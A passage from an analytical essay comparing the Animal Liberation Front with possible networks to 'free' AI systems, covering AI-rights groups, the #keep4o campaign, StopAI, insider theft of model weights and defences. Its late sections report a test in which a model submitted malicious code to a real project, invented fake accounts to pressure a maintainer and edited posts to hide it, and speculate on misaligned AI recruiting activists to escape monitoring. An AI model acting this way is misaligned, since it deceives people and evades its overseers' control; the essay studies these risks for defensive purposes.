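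The book's examples also had advantages that the ALF lacks. Wikipedia editors can correct one another's mistakes, and members of Alcoholics Anonymous can meet every week to share what has helped them. ALF cells give up most of that by keeping apart, so their structure is much more limiting than the one Brafman and Beckstrom admired.

"Admission of failure" also fits the ALF poorly. Lee thought a century of lawful campaigning had failed, but the lawful societies carried on, and the ALF was never what remained of a defeated movement. Garfinkel also thought leaderless movements were unlikely to become less violent over time. But serious attacks have become rare in both Britain and the United States, though this may be due more to the police than to the activists.

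Garfinkel is more convincing about results. SHAC, whose organizers could tell a company what to do and when the pressure would end, won the clearest concessions. By July 2001 Huntingdon had lost all its commercial bank accounts, and in December 2002 its insurer, Marsh, dropped it after a campaign of harassment and vandalism. SHAC still did not close Huntingdon, partly because the British government gave the company a bank account and insurance.

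The ALF can do better at aims that people can achieve a little at a time. Two people who take a dozen hens from a farm have helped those hens whatever anyone else does, just as Alcoholics Anonymous can help one drinker without a national victory. But the two people cannot negotiate an end to egg farming, and neither could a thousand more pairs acting separately.

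## Groups that already campaign to free or protect AI systems

The groups that campaign to free or protect AI systems are small and new, and some may be little more than websites. They still rely mostly on letters and petitions, methods that Ronnie Lee gave up on, but at least one group already talks about direct action.

### SIAIFA's declaration

The Sentient Intelligence and Artificial Intelligence Freedom Alliance (SIAIFA) sounds the most like the ALF. Its founders write in their *Declaration of Digital Rights* that every "potentially conscious" AI system has a right to exist, and that ending one is "an act of violence that must be opposed". They promise technical safeguards, legal advocacy and "direct action when necessary". They sign as "The SIAIFA Collective" and don't give their names.

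SIAIFA's founders don't make clear what they mean by direct action. Elsewhere on its website, the group explains the term as "Building real protection mechanisms, not just theories", which could just mean writing software. But the founders also say they come from "technology, activism, and punk culture" and won't wait for permission from companies or governments, so some readers may well take "direct action" in the ALF's sense.

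The ALF's defenders usually reserve the word "violence" for harm to living beings, but SIAIFA's founders apply it to switching off a computer system. A reader who agrees could see an engineer who shuts down a model as an attacker, and might feel entitled to use force to defend the model. Unlike the ALF's guidelines, SIAIFA's declaration doesn't limit what activists may do to people.

The declaration is also much less practical than the ALF's guidelines. It objects to any company that owns, deletes, modifies or restricts a conscious AI system, but it doesn't tell outsiders what to do about it. It also doesn't say that anyone who acts on its principles may use SIAIFA's name. On SIAIFA's *Join the Resistance* page, visitors can click "Join Now" or offer code, artwork or money, so people become members by signing up, as in an ordinary society.

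The same page lists a "distributed network to provide sanctuary and protection" for AI systems "seeking freedom" as 20% complete. SIAIFA puts its campaign for an AI bill of rights at 35% and its research into companies at 60%, without explaining what the percentages measure. In SIAIFA's *Liberation for Digital Consciousness*, the founders call themselves "fighters", not academics, but they don't report anything they have done. They also offer three manifestos supposedly written by AI, two of them marked "Coming Soon".

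A group's website doesn't show how many people belong to it. SIAIFA publishes no membership figures, and one person with a chatbot could have written its whole site in a weekend. The same caution applies to the United AI Federation, whose website dates its founding to 2026 and describes it as the world's first international organization dedicated to protecting AI rights. The federation is trying to recruit both people and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Its site displays the word "Recruiting" in place of the number of registered agents.

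### UFAIR and its AI co-founders

The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) is a nonprofit founded in Houston in 2024, according to its entry in Stanford University's CodeX TechIndex directory, which still listed it as active in August 2026. The technology news site Futurism reported that UFAIR claimed to consist of three humans and seven AIs, and to have started at the AIs' request.

UFAIR's main spokesman is Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman. The group also publishes statements under the name of Maya, which it calls an AI co-founder. Maya is a persona, a name and manner that a chatbot keeps up in conversation. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In UFAIR's *AI Rights Group Issues Global Warning* (2025), Samadi and his colleagues name other personas that run on models from Google and xAI, and claim to work in more than 15 countries.

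They want companies to publish their policies on deletion and set up review panels before resetting or deactivating a model. They also want a public registry of AIs that have taken part in published advocacy. These are requests to an authority, the opposite of direct action. The test they propose is odd because it would protect AIs that have given interviews or co-written papers. If an AI system could suffer, it could presumably do so without having done either.

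A UFAIR petition written in Maya's name, *Stop the Silent Erasure of Digital Beings*, has shown 183 signatures. That is very few for a group that claims to work in 15 countries, though some supporters may not have signed.

UFAIR can quote the beings it wants to protect, which the ALF never could. But a chatbot's text depends on what users write and how companies have trained it, and a user who wants a persona to plead for its life can often get one to do so. Maya's statements are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o wanted anything. Samadi can't tell whether there is anyone behind Maya's messages, whereas an ALF press officer who receives an anonymous claim knows that a person wrote it, even without knowing who.

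People who believe in such personas don't need UFAIR's permission to try to preserve them. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users who tried to recreate the model for themselves. This is closer to joining by acting than anything UFAIR offers, although most of these users probably wanted a familiar companion back and had no interest in a liberation movement.

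### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many ChatGPT users liked the model GPT-4o for its warmth, which critics called flattery. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be more than 100,000 people.

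They had two weeks to respond, and organized quickly. Reddit users planned street protests at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. More than 20,000 people signed a petition started by Sophie Witt (Briefly, *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*), over a hundred times as many as signed Maya's.

The campaign's shared name was a hashtag, #keep4o. Anyone could post under it without asking permission or knowing anyone else involved, so of all these campaigns it comes closest to the ALF's membership rule. But what participants did was mostly lawful and public, so they didn't need separate cells to protect them.

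The hashtag also left nobody clearly in charge of the campaign's demands. The *#keep4o Community Press Release* (2026), from a "global coalition of AI users and developers", accused OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to make GPT-4o an open-weight model, which would have let other people run it whatever OpenAI decided. Most campaigners could support both, but nobody could have accepted a compromise from OpenAI on everyone's behalf.

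Few of the arguments for keeping GPT-4o seem to have been about freeing an AI. Xu (2026) and a co-author, who sympathized with the campaign, sorted roughly 14,000 posts by the reasons people gave for keeping the model. People cited a trusted relationship with it in 36% of the posts and the failure of replacements in 18%. In the press release, the organizers called GPT-4o a "sophisticated cognitive asset", which is how people talk about property. Some users surely thought the model was conscious, but people could join the campaign simply because they liked the product.

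### What companies have conceded

The GPT-4o campaigners won about six more months of access to the model. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o in 2025 because some subscribers needed more time to change how they worked and preferred the model's style. The return was a concession to customers, and OpenAI withdrew the model when few of them still used it.

OpenAI also didn't delete the model in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the retired models would stay available through its API, which lets programmers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Campaigners who spoke of erasure were therefore describing the model's removal from ChatGPT, though that could still be a loss to someone who couldn't write a program.

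Campaigners say Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone further. According to the petition *Save GPT-4o*, the company formally committed in late 2025 to preserve its models' weights and to interview models before retiring them. The petition also says Anthropic recognized that users form "morally relevant bonds" with models, but Anthropic may have put it differently, since this wording suits the petitioners' case so well.

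A company can respond to complaints about deleting an AI by preserving its weights, which can be stored inexpensively for years and run again later. A laboratory can't revive a dead beagle. But preserving the weights would do little to satisfy people who think a conscious AI has a right to keep running, and nothing to satisfy those who object to a company owning it.

Some campaigners care more about how people treat models that are still in use. The petition *End Torture, Humiliation, and Coercive Abuse in AI Interactions. Set Ethical Standards* objects to a public project, described as an "AI torture chamber", whose makers manipulated representations of pain and pleasure inside language models. It asks American lawmakers, companies and standards bodies to require justification and oversight for such work. This approach is closer to that of the older animal welfare societies, which wanted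 rules for experiments, than to the ALF's.

### How many people believe AI systems are conscious

Survey answers about AI sentience depend heavily on the question. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,099 American adults from November and December 2024. When asked whether sentient robots or AIs exist, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure. More people, 35%, thought sentient AIs were possible.

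News reports often give a much higher figure. Futurism reported that most users believe ChatGPT is conscious, citing a study in which Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming recruited 300 Americans online. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a research review, describes the result more carefully, saying that a majority would attribute "some possibility" of conscious experience to such models. That majority could include people who think ChatGPT is almost certainly not conscious. The review adds that people attribute far less sentience to AI than to living things.

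Researchers also disagree about whether people who use AI more are more likely to believe it is sentient. Colombatto and Fleming found that they were. But Pauketat and colleagues put their questions to another 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that recruits volunteers for studies. This group had much more experience of AI, yet only 11% thought sentient AIs already existed and 64% thought they didn't. The group was also better educated and less religious, so experience of AI may not explain their answers.

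*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the views of the public with those of people who work on AI. About half of all respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness, and about half strongly rejected legal protections for AI similar to human rights. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, and some people in both agreed with each idea.

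Support for rights looks higher when people can choose a weaker version. Verasight's *Americans who use AI for mental health divide over legal rights* reports a September 2025 survey that asked people which of several statements was closest to their views. Of 353 respondents, 38% chose limited rights for some very advanced AIs, 8% chose eventual rights similar to humans', and 34% chose no legal rights. Everyone surveyed used AI for their mental health, so the results can't show what most Americans think.

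People can also be attached to an AI without thinking it is conscious. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) found in May 2026 that 27% of American adults online used AI for emotional or social purposes. Of those users, 24% would miss it "a lot" if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. They make up between 6% and 7% of all American adults online. The GPT-4o campaign suggests that such people will protest when they lose a model.

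In Pauketat and colleagues' representative sample, 17% believed that sentient AIs exist, and only about 3% were vegetarian or vegan, as the later versions of the ALF's guidelines require. These figures don't show that an AI-liberation network would have more potential recruits than the ALF, because saying yes to a survey question requires no sacrifice, whereas vegetarians have changed what they eat every day. None of the AI campaigns has shown that even a small share of those who believe sentient AIs exist would take a risk for one.

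Many people who take the possibility of sentient AI seriously may also oppose creating it. In the same survey, 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. They might have more in common with activists who want to stop AI than with those who want to free it.

### StopAI and open lawbreaking

It is not clear whether anyone has broken the law to free an AI system. SIAIFA lists no such act among its projects, and UFAIR uses press releases and petitions. But if someone copied a company's model to free it, both that person and the company might keep quiet about it.

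Activists in StopAI, who want a permanent international ban on AI as capable as humans, have openly broken the law. In February 2025 they chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher. A jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*. She served a two-week sentence in August 2026, and Democracy Now!, an American news programme, introduced her as probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

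Before the verdict, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail if it helped spread the group's warnings. She gave an interview from jail, and *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) included a human rights group's condemnation of the sentence. The early suffragettes had also used arrest to publicize their cause.

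StopAI's structure is almost the reverse of the ALF's. Morgan (2026) describes an elected leader, a leadership council and a rule of non-violence. Its founders met through PauseAI and started their own group because PauseAI does not allow civil disobedience. In late 2025 StopAI's new leader began to broaden its message beyond human extinction because he thought frightened people tend to shut down, a kind of change that nobody could make to the ALF's message.

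The change also led to a fight. In November 2025 one of the founders, apparently frustrated by the softer message, walked out of a planning meeting. He later came back and asked for access to the group's money. When the leader refused, the founder hit him several times. According to the leader, the founder said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". He later apologized, but StopAI expelled him. When he disappeared, a member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices. Members said they knew of no specific threat.

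StopAI's members knew the man well enough to notice a change in him and tell someone, though his expulsion didn't make him any less dangerous, if he was dangerous at all. Members of an ALF cell might also have noticed, but they could hardly have called the police without exposing themselves.

In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. StopAI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and said the 20-year-old suspect had never been a member (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). Journalists questioned them about it anyway. An ALF press officer could not have said that a suspect had never been a member, because the ALF has no formal membership.

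## Which parts an AI-liberation network could copy

Like the ALF, an AI-liberation network would have no formal membership. It would consist of people who act without central direction to free AI systems from their owners or protect them from shutdown. Nobody has shown that such a network exists, so a comparison must rely on the ALF's record, the few AI campaigns so far and what AI companies publish about their security. This evidence is fairly good for judging who would be able to act, but poor for predicting who would choose to.

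### What "freeing" an AI could mean

When activists take a beagle from a laboratory, the dog goes from a cage to somebody's house. The idea of rescuing an AI system is much less clear and could mean at least three things.

An AI-liberation network could copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. The company would still have the original and could go on using, changing or deleting it. If the model was suffering in the company's service, copying it would not help. The copy is only a file until someone runs it, and then it depends on whoever controls the computers. Copying may also be impossible to reverse. Fur farmers say they recover many of the mink that activists release, but nobody can collect every copy of a file that strangers have downloaded.

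Activists could instead try to prevent a shutdown, as the GPT-4o campaigners did with petitions. Unlike copying, this would keep the original running, but the model would also still be working for its owner. The company can also try again to shut it down, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

People could also run an open-weight model, whose maker has published its weights, without the maker's limits. SIAIFA counts "artificial limitations" on an AI system's intelligence, creativity or self-modification as oppression, so its supporters might see this as liberation. But removing a model's trained refusals means altering the model, and SIAIFA's declaration also opposes "arbitrary modification". The altered model may just be a tool that follows its new user's instructions more readily than it followed the old user's.

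### The membership rule

The ALF's membership rule would be the easiest part to copy. Anyone could write half a page of aims and limits, post it online and invite people to use the name. The #keep4o hashtag is evidence that thousands of people will use a name that is open to anyone on behalf of an AI model. But they risked little by posting, so we can only guess how many would break the law under such a name.

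The ALF's limits on harm would be harder to copy. Its activists must take all necessary precautions against harming people, and a freed hen is no danger to anyone. The strongest AI models might be, because people could use them to attack computer systems or develop weapons. In its 2024 report on the security of model weights, RAND, an American research organization, warned that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Once the weights were public, activists could take no further precautions. A network that followed the ALF's rule could therefore hardly publish the strongest models, even though publishing them is the most obvious way to free them.

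The diet clause has no easy equivalent either. SIAIFA's declaration describes the forced servitude of conscious systems as slavery. For someone who believes today's chatbots are conscious, using one to write emails would be a little like eating meat. But many of the GPT-4o campaigners wanted to keep talking to their model every day. A rule against using AI would exclude them, while a network without that rule would include many people who mainly wanted a product back. Joosse's argument that the ELF gained from including people who disagreed suggests that leaving out the rule would attract more recruits, though his evidence comes from environmentalists.

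### Cells

Small, separate cells would work well for people who run open-weight models. One person with a computer can download a small model without help or permission. Most of this is lawful, so separate cells would have little to protect.

The strongest models are different because their makers keep the weights secret and give few people access to them. If someone inside an AI company copied a model, investigators could start with a list of the employees who had access to it, whereas police may have no suspects after a raid on a mink farm.

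Investigators would probably also have records. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 explains that a second employee has to approve requests for access to weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a plan to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Prosecutors have also convicted insiders. eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* describes one example, though the charges concerned trade secrets and not an attempt to free an AI.

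A company could employ several sympathizers who never form a cell. Suppose 200 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to help copy them. The chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if copying takes two people, the willing employee has to find another. A colleague chosen at random has about a 1% chance of being willing, and an unwilling one might report the conversation. Friends who knew each other's opinions would have better odds, but investigators could trace their friendship. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has surveyed these employees about what they would do.

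Identifying a thief afterwards doesn't prevent the theft, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it could stop every insider. It designed its protections against most attackers who don't work for a government, including "hacktivists", who break into computers for a political cause and are the closest match to ALF raiders who come from outside. But it excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have access to the systems that process the model weights or can request it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's later report, says that the exclusion remains and that Anthropic believes no leading AI developer can yet keep out sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. Arresting a thief who had already published the weights would do less good than arresting an arsonist who planned more fires, because nobody can recall a published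 copy.

### Publicity

An AI-liberation network could copy most of the ALF's publicity, because anonymous messages are free and a website costs little. It would have more trouble proving its claims.

ALF raiders can send photographs of empty cages, and reporters can visit the site. Someone who claimed to have copied a secret model could show it answering questions, but that would prove only that they could use it. For example, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites a source who told Bloomberg that members of a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it to a limited group of testers. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

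The blogger's summary probably describes the same incident. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had obtained a key that let them use several models. Anthropic ended their access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said that nobody had reached the weights. The users had convincing proof that they could talk to the model, but Anthropic could still cut off their access.

Activists would have to publish the weights or let an expert examine them to prove that they had them. Otherwise the public might not be able to tell a theft from a hoax, especially if the company refused to comment. Thieves with other motives could also use the network's name. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page from the security company Irregular, whose chief executive helped write RAND's report, describes possible attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to governments. Any of them could steal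 a model for money or military advantage and claim to have liberated it. The ELF's name could be misused in a similar way to cover insurance fraud, but the weights of a leading model would be worth far more than an insurance payout.

Press coverage would also inspire fewer imitators. Someone in Pennsylvania who reads about a raid in Wisconsin can look for a fur farm nearby, but someone who reads about copied weights can do little unless they work for an AI company. This is an inference from Garfinkel's account of how activists imitate what they see in the news. It doesn't apply to open-weight models, which any reader can download.

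### Support groups

Supporters could raise money for lawyers and write to prisoners, as the ALF's supporters do. One GPT-4o petition drew 20,000 signatures, so there might be donors, though signing is free. Support might do less to encourage volunteers than it does in the ALF, since an engineer who went to prison would probably also lose a well-paid career, which a support group could not easily make up for.

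Supporters would find it harder to stay separate from the people they were helping. Most ALF actions cost too little to need the Supporters Group's money, but a copied model needs computers for as long as anyone wants to run it. If a public group paid for the computers, it would be helping to keep the stolen model running, and its bank records would lead police to them.

### Targets

Two people can act for the ALF because there are butchers' shops and farms in most parts of the country, but the strongest AI models belong to a handful of companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting the know-how behind AI, points out that companies can keep weights together on secured servers. Know-how is much harder to contain because it is spread across documents, conversations and people's memories, and employees can give it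 away by accident at a conference. But it would be of little use to someone who wants to free a particular model, since at best it might help them train a new one.

The ALF also damages property to make using animals more expensive. An AI network could copy this only by risking harm to the systems it wanted to protect. Webb's worry about the mice and spiders in a burning shop would apply too, since an activist who believed AI models were conscious would have to assume a working data centre was full of conscious beings.

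Activists could pressure an AI company's suppliers or insurers, as SHAC did with Huntingdon's. That could work without anyone gaining access to a model, but SHAC needed organizers to run its campaign, and they went to prison.

People are easier to reach than a model's weights. The attempt to firebomb Sam Altman's home in April 2026 is evidence of that, although nothing connects the attack with AI liberation. Activists who could not get near a model might target the people who own or run it, and a few might become violent, though this would not free any models. A new network would also lack the ALF's decades of argument against such attacks.

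### A home for what is freed

A rescued beagle can live in an ordinary house, but running a large AI model at a useful speed normally requires processors with a lot of memory, because they have to hold the model's weights.

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes one byte. The weights then fill 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A common type of AI processor has 80 GB of memory, and 1,000 ÷ 80 is 12.5, so the model needs at least 13 of these processors. The more precisely each number is stored, the more memory it takes.

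| Bytes per parameter | Memory for a trillion parameters | 80 GB processors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 GB | At least 25 |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | At least 13 |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | At least 7 |

These are minimum figures because the processors also need memory for the text they are working on. Anthropic describes weights as "multi-terabyte". If that means at least two terabytes, or 2,000 GB, such a model would need at least 25 processors of this size.

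Activists could save memory by compressing the model, but compression usually changes how a model behaves, at least slightly. Someone who thinks deleting a model is like killing it would have to decide whether the model survives as a compressed copy.

Renting 13 processors at $2 an hour each would cost about $228,000 a year. Prices vary, but this is far more than it costs to keep a dog. Storing the file on a disk would be cheap, but the model would not be running. Activists who copied a model but could not afford to run it would have done no more for it than a company does when it preserves a retired model's weights.

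Running a large model would also leave records. Companies that rent out computers know which accounts use them and who pays the bills, and anyone who bought the processors instead would need a lot of expensive equipment and the electricity to run it. Running the model for a year would leave far more records than Lane's beagle did.

Even rescuers with enough money would find it hard to decide what a good home for a model is. People know roughly what a hen needs, but a language model does nothing until it receives text. Its rescuers could leave it switched on and idle, talk to it, or connect it to the internet and let it act for itself, in which case they would be responsible for whatever it did there. They would also decide when to switch it off, a power that SIAIFA's founders object to companies having.

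SIAIFA is asking volunteers for help with "protection systems, tools, and infrastructure" but does not explain where a sanctuary's computers would come from. Many smaller open-weight models run on a single home computer, so volunteers could easily host them. But rescuing these models is least necessary, because thousands of people may already have copies.

### How likely a copy is to work

A leaderless network would probably struggle to steal the strongest closed models. Few people can access the weights, investigators could identify most of them, and anyone who ran a stolen model would leave records. The ALF's structure works best when activists have no obvious connection to the target, but most people who could copy these models work for the companies that own them.

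An AI-liberation network could easily copy some parts of the ALF's structure, and some insiders may sympathize with it. Some of the AI workers surveyed for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* thought that models were or would become conscious, but the survey doesn't show whether any of them could access a leading company's model weights. An employee who worries about a model's welfare may also worry about what strangers would do with it.

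Anyone can already download a capable model. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two recent open-weight models did about as well in cybersecurity as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So a person who wants a powerful AI outside any company's control may be able to get one lawfully by waiting less than a year.

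That makes theft less necessary for people who want to free AI systems in general, but it does not help people attached to a particular model. The GPT-4o campaigners wanted GPT-4o even though they could have switched to other models, some of them better at most tasks.

The most likely result is therefore a name that anyone can use, mostly for lawful activity. People might run open-weight models, try to preserve their favourite personas and publish statements about AI rights. Model thefts would be very rare and might never happen. That is less reassuring than it would be with the ALF, whose activists needed many raids to free thousands of animals, because a single successful theft could make a strong model available to anyone who wanted it.

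### If a misaligned AI takes part

Unlike the ALF, an AI-liberation network could not be sure that every activist was human, and some of its members might not want to exclude AIs. SIAIFA promises to work directly with AI systems and says that the fight for AI freedom "must include AI voices". A leaderless network would also have nobody to turn an AI away.

This would matter most if the AI were misaligned, meaning it pursued aims its makers and users did not intend. Such a system might gain from being copied, kept running or released from monitoring, which is what the activists would want. It could write their appeals, recruit volunteers or pose as a crowd of supporters.

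A test in July 2026 showed that a model can do some of this without any human telling it to. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. Each model had to break into a simulated network, with internet access on and some of its maker's safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions that went beyond the task, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

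In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. According to AISI's October investigation (AISI, 2026), the model researched the people who ran the project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no sign that anyone came to harm.

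Mythos 5 was trying to complete a test, not to free itself or any other AI, when it invented supporters for a piece of code. But it could presumably invent supporters for a cause too. AISI stresses that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, and can't be certain when the model understood that it was dealing with real people.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated that doubt for AISI by recreating the test in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its arguments were bad. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with models from other companies. In September 2026, AISI also reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out this kind of attack in simulations more often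 than the company's earlier models.

Another part of the incident is closer to leaderless resistance. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the accounts and used them. The agents cooperated through public posts, much as a stranger's communiqué inspired the person who raided the Pennsylvania mink farm. The case was small and all the agents in the test had the same task, so it doesn't show that AI systems would join a common cause.

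An AI writer would make anonymous messages even harder to interpret. Press officers have never known which activists sent them a claim, and they would also be unsure whether a person had sent it. They could still send someone to check physical damage, such as a broken fence. But if most of a network's actions took place online, the same AI system could invent both the actions and the people who praised them. A newcomer might be one of only a dozen humans in an apparent movement of thousands.

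People can also tell a chatbot to write propaganda, so fake supporters would not prove that an AI was misaligned. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists politically motivated individuals among those who have misused AI.

The hardest case for a sincere activist is an AI that asks for help. A system that was suffering and one that wanted to escape supervision could write the same message, and a capable system could also answer follow-up questions convincingly. In a group with regular meetings, somebody might object before the others acted, but an activist in a cell of one might have nobody except the AI to discuss the decision with.

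An AI recruiter could also destroy the protection that separate cells provide. If the same system talked to every cell, it would be a central organizer, as in the earlier example of 40 activists, and police who obtained its conversations might identify everybody. Because it would not face prison itself, it might take risks with the activists who would. Its maker could also notice what it was doing or switch it off, though a copy running on somebody else's computers would be much harder to stop.

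### Possible responses

The most direct response is to make the weights harder to steal. In a newsletter about its 2024 report, RAND advised companies to let fewer people access the weights and to set up programmes for spotting insider threats. Anthropic recommends that when AI can do the work of large teams of top researchers, every developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe.

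Security has drawbacks, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the strictest measures to change how companies work, for example by restricting researchers' travel and communication, although protecting know-how would require more of this than protecting weights. Close surveillance could also discourage employees from admitting that they worry about a model's welfare, so the company would be less likely to hear about the worry before an employee acted on it.

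Employees need a lawful way to raise concerns about how models are treated. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to its rules for staff who report breaches of its scaling policy. The update expanded the reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. These rules cover the company's commitments on catastrophic risk, not the treatment of models, but a company could set up a similar channel for model welfare, with someone who has the authority to investigate complaints and a duty to explain decisions. Users could also have a channel. UFAIR already asks for review panels before companies deactivate a model.

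Nobody has tested whether a welfare channel would prevent lawbreaking. Lawful animal protection societies did not stop people from joining the ALF, partly because activists such as Ronnie Lee thought the societies achieved too little. A welfare channel would probably have to change a company's decisions at least occasionally before sceptical employees trusted it.

A company can't negotiate with a leaderless network, but it can make concessions without a deal. If it preserves the weights of retired models, fewer people will have reason to copy a model to save it from deletion. It could go further and publish the weights of an old model, as some GPT-4o campaigners asked OpenAI to do. The company could never undo this, so it would first need to be confident that people could not do much harm with the model.

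Guarding against false supporters requires different precautions. After the July incident, AISI said it would restrict internet access in its tests and monitor them as they ran. It said ordinary human caution had prevented the worst outcomes, but warned that several attempts had nearly succeeded. A public activist campaign can check that its supporters exist by meeting them in person, but separate cells can't do that without giving up some of their separation.

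Governments could impose harsh sentences on people who break the law for AI systems, but this might bring in recruits. Garfinkel quoted a left-wing magazine's comparison of two sentences in Eugene, Oregon. A drunk driver who killed a woman got ten years in prison, while a young ELF activist got 22 years and eight months for burning three SUVs. Garfinkel thought sentences that looked so disproportionate were unlikely to deter people and might make the cause seem just. He suggested treating the violence more like a public health problem. He also advised against calling animal rights and environmental groups terrorists, and against issuing more subpoenas like the one that brought Rosebraugh before Congress. That subpoena angered sympathizers and produced no new information.

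His evidence that harsh sentences recruit people is thin, because anger in a magazine does not show that any of its readers went on to break the law. But Carson and colleagues lend some support to the other half of his argument. They found signs that prosecutions deterred American activists, but none that longer sentences did. If the same is true of AI activists, governments would gain more from catching people reliably than from punishing them severely.

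Stealing a dangerous model could still justify a long sentence, because strangers could do far more harm with the model than anyone could by burning three cars. Chaining a company's doors shut is a much smaller offence. Even Wynd Kaufmyn's two weeks in jail brought her cause publicity, and a sentence of several years would probably have brought it much more.
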